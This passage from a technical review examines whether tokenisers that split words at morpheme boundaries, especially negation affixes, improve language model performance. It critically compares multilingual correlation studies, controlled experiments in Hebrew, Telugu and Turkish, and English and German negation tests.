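To test whether the match between tokens and morphemes predicts performance, Arnett and colleagues collected published results for Llama 2, XGLM and four sizes of BLOOM on seven tasks. The tasks include XCOPA (reasoning about causes), XNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and SIB-200 (identifying the topic of a text). For Llama 3 and Gemma 3, they used MultiBLiMP, which tests whether a model makes the verb agree with its subject. None of these four tests targets negation.

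Bigger models score better, and so do models trained on more text in the language. Arnett and colleagues therefore started with a regression that predicted scores from model size and the language's share of the training data, allowing for each task's difficulty. Adding alignment recall improved the prediction by a statistically significant margin, but adding alignment precision did not. I would not rely on either test, because the statistic for precision is negative, which shouldn't be possible when one regression contains the other and both are properly fitted to the same data.

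Alignment accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in scores when measured by recall (R² = 0.024) and 0.5% when measured by precision (R² = 0.005). Both correlations were negative, so better alignment went with slightly worse results. Arnett and colleagues found a small negative correlation in every version of the analysis, whether or not they weighted frequent words or included whole words.

Recall is often high because the tokeniser breaks a language's script into fragments, as in Georgian, and models tend to know such languages poorly. That alone could produce a negative correlation between recall and performance, so the correlation doesn't show that splitting words at morpheme boundaries does harm. Arnett and colleagues don't treat their result as conclusive, and suggest that alignment may matter only in combination with other properties of a tokeniser.

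### Are agglutinative languages harder?

The 22-language version of MorphScore came from work on a different question: why language models tend to do worse in agglutinative languages such as Turkish than in fusional ones. Splitting words in the wrong places is an obvious possible cause, since agglutinative languages put so many morphemes in a word. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) first confirmed the gap, partly with 1,989 small monolingual models, and then scored the tokenisers of such models on 11 agglutinative and 11 fusional languages.

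Agglutinative languages had better alignment than fusional ones, at 66.3% against 53.3%. These figures use the old score, which ignores extra cuts, and words in agglutinative languages get more of them. But Arnett and Bergen found that word length and the number of tokens explained very little of the difference. The groups also overlap a good deal. Turkish scored 59% and English 78%, while Kurdish, which is fusional, scored 20%.

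Alignment also did not predict perplexity (p = 0.58), a measure of how badly a model predicts text. That regression had only about 15 data points, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

Adjusting for the amount of training text did shrink the gap between agglutinative and fusional languages. The same content takes up to five times as many bytes in some languages as in English, partly because scripts such as Khmer take three bytes per character. A megabyte of text in those languages therefore gives a model less to learn from. Arnett and Bergen also tested a second family of models, whose developers had scaled the training text to compensate. Average perplexity was still 8% higher for agglutinative languages than for fusional ones (144 versus 133), but the difference was no longer statistically significant and left much less for morphology to explain.

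### Clean and alien cuts within one model

In *Evaluating Subword Tokenization*, Batsuren, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about alignment. They studied only English and compared words within each model instead of comparing languages.

Their program sorts words by how a tokeniser cuts them. Some words are single tokens. A split is "alien" if at least two of its tokens aren't meaningful parts of the word, as when a GPT tokeniser cuts "jogging" into "j" and "ogging". Other splits count as morphological, even if a token contains more than one morpheme. For example, "neutral" and "ised" is a morphological split, although "ised" joins two suffixes.

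Batsuren and colleagues then trained four models of the BERT type to judge whether a definition fits a word, and tested them on words that were not in the training examples. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Whole word | Morphological split | Alien split |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 93.3 | 71.4 | 67.2 |
| BERT | 95.3 | 77.0 | 72.4 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 72.4 | 66.8 |
| DeBERTa | 95.9 | 75.5 | 68.4 |

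Alien splits lowered each model's score by 4 to 7 points in the first task, and lowered scores by 3 to 7 points in a second task about recognising inflections, derivations and compounds. In a third task, which asked whether two words are related in meaning, the models averaged 89.6% when both words had morphological splits and 77.7% when both had alien ones.

The effect is consistent, but the two columns contain different words. ALBERT's tokeniser splits "clerking" into "clerk" and "ing" because "clerk" is common enough to have its own token. The model has also had more chances to learn the meaning of a common stem, so some of the gap may come from that familiarity. Isolating the effect of the split would require giving the model the same word split in two different ways.

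These tasks also present words without context. Batsuren and colleagues point out that in a sentence, a model can often get the right answer from the surrounding words despite a bad split. They tried one existing test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. BERT scored 74.6% on words with morphological splits and 59.3% on words with alien splits. RoBERTa scored 63.3% and 62.4%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Only about one word in twenty had a morphological split, so these scores are unreliable.

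Both sets of findings can be right. A model may lose a few points on rare words out of context because they are split badly, but that loss would barely change a language's average score for topic classification, where the amount of training text matters far more. Earlier research is just as divided. Arnett and Bergen cite studies that found a benefit from morpheme-aligned tokens in eight languages, including Hebrew and Arabic, and studies that found none in eight, including Czech and Turkish. Korean is in both groups.

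### Counting tokens instead

Most comparisons of tokenisers use a simpler measure, fertility, which is the average number of tokens per word. The minimum is 1, and as *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (2020) explains, a tokeniser reaches it only if its vocabulary contains every word in the text. Measuring fertility doesn't require identifying morphemes, but it does require counting words, which is hard in languages written without spaces. To compare across languages, researchers often count the tokens in translations of the same text.

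The same text can take far more tokens in one language than in another. In an example from the CLEAR study of September 2026, a sentence takes 13 tokens in English, 26 in Malayalam and 78 in Amharic. Camara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, ran seven tokenisers from 2023 and 2024 on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. Amharic needed up to 10 times as many tokens as the baseline with older tokenisers and 6.8 times as many with the newest commercial one.

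Unequal training data only partly explains the gaps between languages. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, 2025) compared about 7,000 tokenisers, each for one of 97 languages, and found that gaps remained even with equal amounts of data and equal vocabulary sizes. Enlarging every vocabulary didn't close them, but choosing a suitable size for each language narrowed them considerably, as did letting tokens extend across spaces.

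Token count has a better record than alignment as a predictor of performance, but that record is mixed. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that higher fertility (more tokens per word) went with lower accuracy across ten models and 16 African languages, but Arnett and Bergen found no correlation between token count and perplexity in their single-language models. The title of an October 2026 paper states its conclusion: *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*.

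A word's token count does not show where the word is cut, so a high count is not a sign of broken morphemes. Both "gel, me, di" and "g, elm, edi" split *gelmedi* into three tokens, but only the first respects its morphemes. The split "gelm, edi" has fewer tokens than the correct one, but it divides the negative morpheme "me" between them.

Some languages also need more cuts than others. By Greenberg's count, a tokeniser that separated every morpheme would have more than twice the fertility in Greenlandic that it has in English. *Beyond Fertility* (2025) points out that fertility can't distinguish cuts the language requires from cuts caused by a badly allocated vocabulary. Where a tokeniser has to spell out Amharic letters in bytes, most of the cuts are caused by the vocabulary.

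In Camara, the ratio of tokens to the baseline for Guarani and Quechua was about 24% lower with a vocabulary built from Portuguese than with the global tokenisers. Neither language is related to Portuguese, so the lower ratio can hardly come from a better match with their morphemes.

### What finished models can't separate

The amount of training text confounds all of the correlations across languages. A language with little text in the tokeniser's training sample gets few tokens of its own, so its words are cut more often and in worse places. The model is usually also trained on little text in that language, which lowers its scores. Bad cuts and low scores would therefore occur together even if the cuts did no harm.

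*LAMB* (2026), a study of language models for Latin, found that lower fertility went with higher scores in part-of-speech tagging across 12 tokenisers, with a correlation of −0.94. The paper attributes this partly to overlap between the tokeniser's training texts and the model's. Its own model, LAMB, was trained on a different corpus from its tokeniser, and it has the top scores despite having the highest fertility of the Latin models.

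BLOOM and XGLM are the only models in the 70-language study whose developers published the share of each language in the training data. For the Llama and Gemma models, Arnett and colleagues used estimates that other researchers had derived from the tokenisers' merges. The statistical control for training data is therefore less reliable, because it partly reflects the tokeniser, whose effect it should help to isolate.

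The small number of tokenisers is a further limit. The seventy languages share only five vocabularies, and each vocabulary belongs to models with their own data, design and training. If XGLM does poorly on a task, we can't tell whether the cause is its relatively good segmentation or something else about the model. Separating these effects requires models that differ only in their tokeniser.

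## What happens when only the tokeniser is changed?

Researchers can isolate a tokeniser's effect by training several models from scratch with the same architecture and source of text but different tokenisers. If the results differ by more than they would across repeated runs with the same tokeniser, the tokeniser is the likely cause. Training from scratch is expensive, so these experiments use small models and few languages.

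### An early experiment in Hebrew

Hebrew attaches short words such as "and", "that" and "from" to the front of the next word, and possessives such as "our" to the end, so one written word can mean "and as our liberation". Gueta, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Explicit Morphological Knowledge Improves Pre-training of Language Models for Hebrew*, compared ordinary WordPiece with two methods that detach these pieces first. One uses a segmentation program that considers context. The other uses a fixed rule that detaches any letters that could be an affix. For example, it takes the first letter off the Hebrew word for "liberation" because that letter can also mean "that".

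They trained BERT-type models with each method at three vocabulary sizes. With 32,000 tokens, the scores out of 100 were:

| Task | WordPiece | Segmentation program | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 83.0 | 86.4 | 85.7 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 96.2 | 96.4 | 96.3 |
| Dependency parsing | 88.3 | 89.3 | 87.3 |
| Answering questions (ParaShoot) | 35.9 | 38.4 | 24.0 |
| Answering questions (HeQ) | 58.6 | 54.7 | 44.7 |

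The segmentation program helped most with names, which are often rare and often carry a prefix. It added one point in dependency parsing, the task of working out which word each word depends on grammatically. In question answering, it raised one score and lowered the other, and Gueta and colleagues drew no conclusion from tests on which every model did poorly. Separating affixes can also do harm. The fixed rule's false cuts lowered scores on the same tests by 12 to 14 points.

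With a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, the program's advantage in parsing and recognising names seemed to disappear. Gueta and colleagues suggest that the larger vocabulary let the model memorise more word forms whole. If so, splitting at morpheme boundaries matters mainly for words that aren't in the vocabulary.

### Fourteen tokenisers in five languages

Altıntaş and colleagues trained a model of about one billion parameters with each of 14 existing tokenisers. The training text was a mix of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi, with English the largest part. Where two vocabularies shared a token, both models started with the same internal values for it.

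The test consists of 40 easy questions, such as how many continents there are. Native speakers translated them and then altered them in ways that keep the meaning, for example with typing errors, missing accents or different suffixes. The main measure is the share of its accuracy that a model loses:

drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions

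A negative drop means that the model did better on the altered questions. The Turkish results for six of the tokenisers, with the average for all 14, were:

| Tokeniser | Accuracy, original | Drop, derivation changed | Drop, inflection changed | Drop, spelling errors | Drop, grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
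| Gemma 2 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| TokenMonster | 0.78 | −0.12 | −0.09 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| ByT5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| All 14 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

Correct changes of word form caused small average losses, 4% for derivation and 7% for inflection. Spelling errors caused losses about three times as large. The Turkish test has only about 30 items for each type of change, so small differences between tokenisers mean little.

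This tolerance for new suffixes doesn't show whether a model can handle negation, because none of the 40 basic questions contains a "not" and the alterations never reverse the meaning. A model that ignored Turkish suffixes altogether would look perfectly robust here, but it would miss the negative suffix *-me-* in *gelmedi* ("did not come").

Where a tokeniser cuts words explains little by itself, as one of the grammatical errors shows. The error changes *saatteki*, "in the hour", to *saatdeki*. The stem is *saat*, "hour". Gemma 2's tokeniser cuts the correct form into "sa", "atte" and "ki", but the misspelling into its actual morphemes, "saat", "de" and "ki". XGLM's tokeniser keeps the stem whole in both forms. TokenMonster's breaks it in both, into "sa", "at", "tek", "i" and "sa", "a", "td", "ek", "i". Yet over all the Turkish grammatical errors, the TokenMonster model lost 3% of its accuracy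 and the XGLM model lost 23%.

### Why TokenMonster and ByT5 held up

TokenMonster has only 32,000 tokens, learned from English text, but its average drop over all the languages and types of change was 0.17, compared with 0.22 to 0.27 for the other 13 tokenisers. It looks ahead before choosing where to split the text, and it uses the same token for a word whether or not a space comes before it, where many tokenisers have two. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency explains its robustness.

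TokenMonster also had the lowest accuracy on the original questions, at 76% against an average of 84%, which a relative measure doesn't show. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of accuracy after the alterations, about 63% for TokenMonster and 67% for XGLM. In Turkish, TokenMonster does have an advantage in absolute terms, as the same calculation for spelling errors gives about 75% for TokenMonster and 60% for XGLM.

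ByT5's tokeniser turns text into bytes, so a typing error changes a byte or two and leaves the rest of the word unchanged. With a learned vocabulary, one wrong letter can change every token boundary in the word. ByT5's average drop was 0.22, level with three other tokenisers, and it did well on spelling and grammatical errors. However, it uses 6.5 tokens for an average Turkish word, while XGLM's tokeniser uses 1.7.

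Altıntaş and colleagues trained the model with Llama 3.2's tokeniser three times, from different random starting values, to see how much the results vary by chance. The average drops were 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. Most of the 14 tokenisers fall within about the same range, so their order could easily change in another run. Only TokenMonster is clearly outside that range.

### Equal tokens or equal text

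Each of the 14 models was trained on about 100 billion tokens, but the amount of text differed because a token can cover one letter or a whole word. For example, 21 tokens cover three Turkish words like *gelmedi* if the tokeniser splits each into seven bytes, seven if it splits each into three morphemes, and 21 if it keeps each word whole. The ByT5 model was trained on 100 gigabytes of text, the TokenMonster model on 216, the Llama 3.2 model on 452 and the XGLM model on 477.

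Giving every model the same text creates a different inequality, because a model with shorter tokens needs more training steps and so gets more computation and more updates to its weights. Altıntaş and colleagues consider this the worse of the two problems, since the length of training strongly affects performance. Equal text is still the better basis for comparison when a language has little written text, because it shows how much a model can learn from all of it. If text is plentiful and computing time is limited, comparing models on equal tokens is closer to the choice developers actually face.

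As a check, they retrained four of the models on identical text:

| Tokeniser | Tokens needed for the text (billions) | Average drop, equal tokens | Average drop, equal text | Turkish accuracy, equal tokens | Turkish accuracy, equal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 100.2 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 | 104.9 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3 | 114.9 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
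| Comma | 169.8 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The drops hardly changed, and Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that robustness comes from the tokeniser, not the amount of training text. The result partly supports this, but Comma lost its lead over the other three, and the check left out ByT5 and TokenMonster, whose models were trained on the least text and whose robustness most needed explaining.

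The last two columns give a reason to be cautious about the accuracy figures. The Gemma 2 model scored ten points lower in Turkish the second time, although its training was only about 4% shorter. Ten points is four questions out of 40, and most of the differences between tokenisers on the original Turkish questions are no larger than that.

### BPE against unigram in Telugu

Existing tokenisers differ in many ways at once, including algorithm, vocabulary size and training text. Vemula, Sharma and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology*, trained their own so they could change these one at a time. They built 72 small BERT-type models for Telugu (an agglutinative language of southern India), Hindi and English, with 10 million sentences per language.

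They trained BPE and unigram tokenisers on plain text and on text that a program had already split into likely morphemes. Morfessor, the first such program, infers the morphemes from letter patterns in a word list. The second, which they used only for Telugu, is an analyser with hand-written knowledge of the grammar. To score alignment, they combined the precision and recall of the cuts into one number, F1, which is high only if both are high. With a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, the Telugu results were:

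| Tokeniser | Alignment (F1) | Tagging and parsing | Text classification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 0.27 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 65.8 |
| BPE after Morfessor | 0.29 | 72.7 | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| BPE after the analyser | 0.52 | 70.4 | 68.3 | 65.6 |
| Unigram | 0.42 | 83.0 | 81.6 | 77.3 |
| Unigram after Morfessor | 0.38 | 82.3 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Unigram after the analyser | 0.79 | 81.6 | 79.0 | 74.3 |

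Unigram scored 7 to 12 points higher than BPE overall, with or without preprocessing. Alignment doesn't explain the gap, because BPE after the analyser is better aligned than plain unigram but scores almost 12 points lower. Alignment doesn't explain the differences within each algorithm either. The analyser nearly doubled alignment for both, but the overall score fell slightly for BPE and by three points for unigram. Morfessor barely changed BPE's alignment but improved its score.

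The alignment scores also favour the analyser, because Vemula and colleagues took their reference splits from it. They checked the splits by hand and found few errors, but a tokeniser trained on the analyser's output still has an advantage.

They then tested statistically how much alignment explains when the algorithm and pre-splitting method are held fixed. On tagging and parsing tasks, including finding names, a 0.1 increase in alignment F1 was associated with a score about 1.3 points higher, compared with a gap of 11.8 points between plain unigram and plain BPE. Alignment had no significant effect on text classification or similarity.

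Even the 1.3 points are doubtful. The test covers 18 Telugu tokenisers, and Vemula and colleagues call it exploratory. It also does not account for vocabulary size. In all three unigram rows, a larger vocabulary brought both better alignment and better tagging and parsing, so the apparent benefit of alignment could come from vocabulary size. Hindi and English had only 12 tokenisers each, too few for the same analysis.

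Vemula and colleagues could not explain why unigram did so well, and its lead is large enough to treat with caution. Plain BPE did barely better than splitting Telugu into single characters. On one task, judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, all nine BPE models scored exactly 47.63%, which suggests that they gave the same answer for every pair. Something other than how well BPE split the words may have lowered the models' scores.

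### Grammar and meaning in Turkish

Where a tokeniser splits words should matter most in tasks that depend on grammar, because suffixes carry much of the grammar in a language like Turkish. Judging the sentiment of a review may require only a few telling words. The Hebrew and Telugu results offer some support for this, since parsing improved but classification and question answering did not improve consistently.

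In *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale*, Altinok (2026) tested the effect of changing only the tokeniser. The study used 21 WordPiece tokenisers, combining seven vocabulary sizes, from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, with three amounts of tokeniser training text (5, 20 and 80 gigabytes). Altinok then trained a BERT-type model with each tokeniser, always on the full 80 gigabytes. Unlike MorphScore, the study's alignment test separates every suffix, including negation, so it divides *gelmeyecekti*, "was not going to come", into *gel-me-yecek-ti*.

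These are results for tokenisers trained on 80 gigabytes. The alignment column averages over all three amounts.

| Vocabulary | Tokens per word | Alignment (F1) | Parsing | Inference | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6.6 | – | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.828 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.841 |
| 32,000 | 1.7 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.847 |
| 52,000 | 1.4 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.857 |
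| 128,000 | 1.2 | – | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.855 |

As the vocabulary grew from the smallest size to 52,000 tokens, scores rose by four points on parsing, three on sentiment and seven on inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Parsing, the task that depends most on grammar, did not benefit most. Part of the improvement may come from training on more text. Altinok trained every model for a million steps, and a model that uses 6.6 tokens per word gets through far less text in those steps than one that uses 1.4.

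Altinok concludes that better alignment helps grammar tasks more than meaning tasks, and recommends a vocabulary of 32,000 to 52,000 tokens. The range looks sensible, but the argument about alignment is weak. As the vocabulary grows from 32,000 to 52,000 tokens, alignment falls and all three task scores rise. The 32,000-token tokeniser trained on 5 gigabytes has the worst parsing score in the study, 0.43, although Altinok recommends that kind of tokeniser for work that depends on morphology.

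The alignment column has gaps because some tokenisers with vocabularies of 2,000, 20,000 and 128,000 tokens split words into nearly single letters in the alignment test. For the 128,000-token vocabulary, this contradicts the 1.2 tokens per word that Altinok reports elsewhere. Altinok excludes these sizes from the averages, which leaves four points for estimating a relationship.

In the most direct test of grammar, models judge whether sentences are grammatical, with a score of 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. Most of the new models scored 0 and the best scored 0.13, while BERTurk, an established Turkish model, scores 0.42. The new models were too weak for the test to show any effect of the tokeniser.

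Training the tokeniser on more text had little effect once the vocabulary was large enough. With a vocabulary of 52,000 tokens, increasing the text from 5 to 80 gigabytes left the parsing score at 0.68 and raised the sentiment score from 85.4% to 85.7%.

For one negative film review, Altinok also estimated which tokens most influenced the sentiment model. With all five tokenisers in this comparison, the phrase *memnun etmedi*, "did not satisfy", had the most influence or close to it. Some of the tokenisers kept the stem, negation and past tense of *etmedi* together in one token. This is only one sentence, but the result is consistent with the idea that a model can learn a frequent negative verb as a unit.

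### Why correlations across finished models can differ

The 70-language study found that better alignment went with slightly worse results, whereas in the Telugu experiment better alignment tended to go with higher overall scores (a moderate rank correlation of 0.47). The two findings are compatible because the 70-language study compares languages with very unequal amounts of training text. The Telugu experiment avoids that source of error, since all its tokenisers were trained on Telugu text and all its models on the same collection of it.

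But the positive correlation in Telugu is misleading, because unigram tokenisers generally align better with morpheme boundaries than BPE tokenisers and also score higher. Pooling the two therefore makes alignment look useful, and the relationship largely disappears when the algorithm is held constant. Changing "only the tokeniser" still changes several things, so an experiment can show that the choice of tokeniser matters without showing that morpheme boundaries are the reason.

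The training mix also differs from that of most finished models. Altıntaş and colleagues gave Turkish a far larger share than it would have in a hundred-language model, and they note that this may hide problems that arise when many languages share limited space in one model.

### From small models to large ones

The vocabulary accounts for a large share of the parameters in a very small model. The Telugu models have 8.5 million parameters plus a list of 384 numbers for each token. With 8,192 tokens, these lists add about 3 million parameters, and with 50,277 tokens they add about 19 million, more than twice the rest of the model. A larger vocabulary therefore also makes these models much larger, whereas it would only slightly enlarge a model with many billions of parameters.

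Large models are also trained on far more text. If a tokeniser fuses the negative suffix with the stem in hundreds of Turkish verbs, many of the fused tokens may appear too rarely in a small model's training data for the model to learn what they mean, but often in a large model's. Poor segmentation would then do less harm in large models, though the extra text would help least with rare verbs.

Altıntaş and colleagues compared models of different sizes that all used Llama 3.2's tokeniser. As size increased from 300 million to 7 billion parameters, accuracy on the original questions rose from 78% to 93%, but the average drop on altered questions only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. They conclude that the tokeniser matters more for robustness than the model's size. Size helped more with typing errors and similar noise in languages other than English, where the drop fell from 0.26 to 0.14, than with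 changes of word form, where it stayed between 0.06 and 0.08.

Longer training appears to help more. Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model uses the same tokeniser as one of the 14 small models, but its average drop is 0.11, compared with 0.26 for the small model. The two also differ in size and training text, so the improvement cannot be attributed to longer training alone. But because they share a tokeniser, the tokeniser alone does not determine the size of the drop.

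These experiments don't show whether the gaps between tokenisers shrink as models grow, because Altıntaş and colleagues enlarged the model for only one tokeniser. Answering that would require testing at least two tokenisers, each with models of several sizes. The small models were also tested on easier tasks than a chatbot faces. Those in the Hebrew, Telugu and Turkish studies label or classify text after extra training on each task, and the 14 models choose among four given answers. None of these tests requires a model to produce the negative suffix *-me-* itself, as it would have to when writing Turkish.

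## Does splitting a negation marker change what a model understands?

Scores in parsing or topic classification seldom depend on a single "not", so researchers need a different test to find out whether a badly split negation marker misleads a model. The test needs words in which the tokeniser sometimes keeps the marker intact and sometimes breaks it, and questions whose answers depend on that marker. The most thorough attempt is an English study by Truong and colleagues, published in June 2024. The most capable model they tested was the original GPT-4, so the scores are out of date.

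### How often English affixes stay whole

The words come from a dictionary, compiled by other researchers in 2016, of 2,089 English words with a negative affix, such as "unintended", and 2,055 related words without negation, such as "intended". In Truong and colleagues' test, T5's tokeniser did best, correctly splitting off the affix as its own token in 75% of the negated words. BERT's did so in 52%.

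Most of the failures were under-segmentation. Tokenisers often turned the *il-* of "illogical" into "ill", the *ir-* of "irregular" into "irre" and the *a-* of "asymmetric" into "as".

The test also counts a negated word left whole as under-segmented. Such words are usually common, and a model trained on thousands of uses of "unable" hardly needs a separate "un" to process its meaning. The split "antic, l, inal" is more worrying, because "anticlinal" is rare and its first token looks like a different word. The test puts both cases in one category, so a score of 52% doesn't mean that the tokeniser obscures the other 48% of the negations.

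### Correct splits and correct answers

Truong and colleagues then asked eight models whether each word contains a negation. They trained the five smaller models on 80% of the words and tested them on the rest. They gave the three larger models instructions and two worked examples instead, "decentralize" (negation) and "deserve" (no negation). All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct splits | Accuracy, negated words | Accuracy, other words |
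|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (trained) | 52 | 94.0 | 95.9 |
| RoBERTa (trained) | 61 | 93.1 | 96.4 |
| GPT-2 (trained) | 61 | 92.8 | 94.9 |
| XLNet (trained) | 71 | 95.0 | 91.5 |
| ALBERT (trained) | 74 | 93.3 | 95.6 |
| Llama 2 13B (prompted) | 66 | 76.7 | 93.8 |
| GPT-4 (prompted) | 67 | 89.0 | 99.7 |
| Flan-T5 (prompted) | 75 | 85.5 | 99.3 |

BERT has the worst splits in the table but the best overall accuracy of the five trained models, 94.9%. Training may hide some of the harm from bad splits, because the same affixes recur in the training and test words. A model can learn that "irre" begins a negative word much as it can learn that "ir" does.

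For the prompted models, Truong and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between correct splits and correct answers on the negated words, although their introduction mentions a weak positive one. Correct splits were somewhat more common among the words the models got right. Even a clear correlation could reflect word frequency, as in the comparison of morphological and alien splits.

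Of GPT-4's 235 mistakes, about 42% involved affixes that reverse an action or a direction, as in "detach" and "downstairs", and another 13% involved words for insufficiency, such as "underpay". GPT-4 didn't label "downstairs" as a negation, and many English speakers wouldn't either. A further 11% were errors in the dictionary, which lists "uncle" and "intense" as negated words. Ordinary negations such as "illicit" and "immortal" made up 17%, or about 40 words out of more than 2,000. Most of the mistakes therefore depend on what counts as negation, which a tokeniser can't determine.

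### What a hyphen changes

A hyphen usually forces a cut between the affix and the stem. When Truong and colleagues rewrote "unintended" as "un-intended", and the other negated words in the same way, both the splits and the answers improved:

| Model | Correct splits, plain | Correct splits, hyphen | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, hyphen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 66 | 98 | 76.7 | 95.6 |
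| Flan-T5 | 75 | 97 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
| GPT-4 | 67 | 93 | 89.0 | 91.6 |

The paper reports larger gains, such as 24.9 points for Llama 2, because it compares the hyphenated words with an earlier run that had no detailed instructions or examples. With the same prompt for hyphenated and unhyphenated words, Llama 2 gains 18.9 points and GPT-4 gains 2.6. Adding the instructions and examples had already raised GPT-4's accuracy on negated words by 10.7 points, about four times the gain from adding the hyphen.

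Llama 2's large improvement is the best evidence in the study that broken affixes do harm. But a hyphen changes more than the tokens. It marks where the prefix ends, which ordinary spelling does not. It also makes the stem almost a separate word, so "intended" appears in a form more familiar to the model. And since the prompt explains negation in terms of prefixes and suffixes, an unusual hyphen after *un-* nearly reveals the answer.

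The test also had no hyphenated words without negation, so a model that answered "true" to every word with a hyphen would have scored 100%. Adding "de-serve" and "re-turn" would have exposed that shortcut.

### Invented words and false markers

Invented words provide part of the missing control. Truong and colleagues attached 40 negative and 40 other affixes to 11 made-up words, producing forms such as "dis-roagly" and "auto-roagly". The models almost always recognised that forms without a negative affix were not negative. GPT-4 made no mistakes on these, Llama 2 scored 99.1% and Flan-T5 scored 96.4%. So the models were not simply treating every hyphen as a sign of negation, although affixes like *auto-* and *-ism* are easy to rule out.

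GPT-4 scored only 43.4% on the forms with a negative affix, Llama 2 57.5% and Flan-T5 62.7%, even though the tokenisers had kept the affixes intact. Most of the errors came from ambiguous affixes such as *a-*, *para-* and *re-*. *Re-* rarely negates in English, and "re-vibble" sounds more like vibbling again than not vibbling, so GPT-4's low score is partly due to a doubtful answer key.

The mix of affixes also affects the score, because each appears 11 times in this test and a rare one like *ef-* counts as much as *un-*. When Truong and colleagues broke down the results for real words by affix, right and wrong answers were also about equal overall. That fits GPT-4's 89% only if the breakdown weights rare and common affixes equally. If so, GPT-4 also did badly with rare affixes in real words, and the invented stems added little difficulty. Either way, an intact affix isn't enough, because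 the model also has to identify whether the affix negates that particular stem.

A tokeniser can also create a false negation marker. The study includes 330 words without negation that T5's tokeniser splits so that the first or last token matches a negative affix. Flan-T5 answered correctly for 95.8% of them, which leaves about 14 errors. Most of these were on words beginning with *uni-*, such as "unidirectional", where the tokeniser had split off "un". The false "un" very probably caused these errors, since it would explain why they cluster on such words.

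### Affixes and sentiment

A word can contain a negation and still be positive, like "fearless". When Truong and colleagues asked models for the sentiment of single words with negative affixes, the models were almost perfect on unfavourable words but did poorly on neutral and positive ones. Flan-T5 and Llama 2 detected the affix but gave it too much weight, so they labelled too many neutral words negative. GPT-4 often labelled positive words neutral.

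They then tested sentences from two standard datasets of film reviews. Sentences with negative affixes were about as easy as others in one dataset and easier in the other. Replacing the affix with "not", so that "uninteresting" became "not interesting", slightly lowered accuracy. If broken affixes were a serious obstacle, the replacement should have helped, because "not" is nearly always a token of its own.

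The comparison has weaknesses. "Not interesting" is milder than "uninteresting", and a review usually contains other clues to the writer's opinion. Both datasets had also been public for a decade or more, so the models may have seen the original sentences in training but not the rewritten ones.

### Newer English results

*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) compared affixes with separate negative words on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain negation. RoBERTa answered 51.3% of questions correctly when the marker was an affix and 57.2% when it was a single word. Llama 3.2 3B scored 56.4% and 60.5%, and BERT scored about 47% on both. The two groups contain different questions, so the gaps could come from differences in difficulty.

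Tan and Blanco further trained the models to predict whether the next sentence in a Wikipedia article would contain a negation. The version in which all the negations were affixes raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 51.3% to 65.5% on affixes and from 57.2% to 70.7% on single words. The tokeniser was the same before and after, so the way it splits words was not what had kept accuracy about 14 points lower.

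A lack of practice with affixes was not the main problem either. As a control, Tan and Blanco trained RoBERTa on pairs of sentences without negation, and its overall score rose from 54.1% to 63.9%. Training with affixes raised it to 68.0% and training with single words to 65.2%, so most of RoBERTa's gain came from the extra training itself. In the other models, the control training lowered the score, while training with affixes still gave the best results on CondaQA, though the gain for Llama 3.2 3B was under one point.

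### Deleting *un-* in German translation

German can negate with the separate word *nicht*, the determiner *kein* ("no") or the prefix *un-*, so researchers can test how different types of token affect each type of negation. In *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?*, Sennrich (2016) did this with English-to-German translation. Each test item pairs a human translation with a copy that has one error. For "the timing is uncertain", the human translation has *unsicher* and the faulty copy has *sicher*, "certain". A system passes if it gives the human translation the higher probability.

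Sennrich trained three systems. One reads and writes BPE tokens, one reads BPE tokens and writes single characters, and one uses characters on both sides. These are the percentages of items they passed:

| Error in the faulty copy | Items | BPE to BPE | BPE to characters | Characters to characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *nicht* deleted | 2,919 | 93.0 | 91.0 | 91.5 |
| *kein* changed to *ein* | 538 | 88.7 | 85.1 | 86.4 |
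| *un-* deleted | 586 | 86.5 | 78.8 | 80.5 |
| *nicht* inserted | 1,297 | 94.8 | 92.7 | 92.1 |
| *ein* changed to *kein* | 10,219 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| *un-* inserted | 11,244 | 97.1 | 98.7 | 98.8 |

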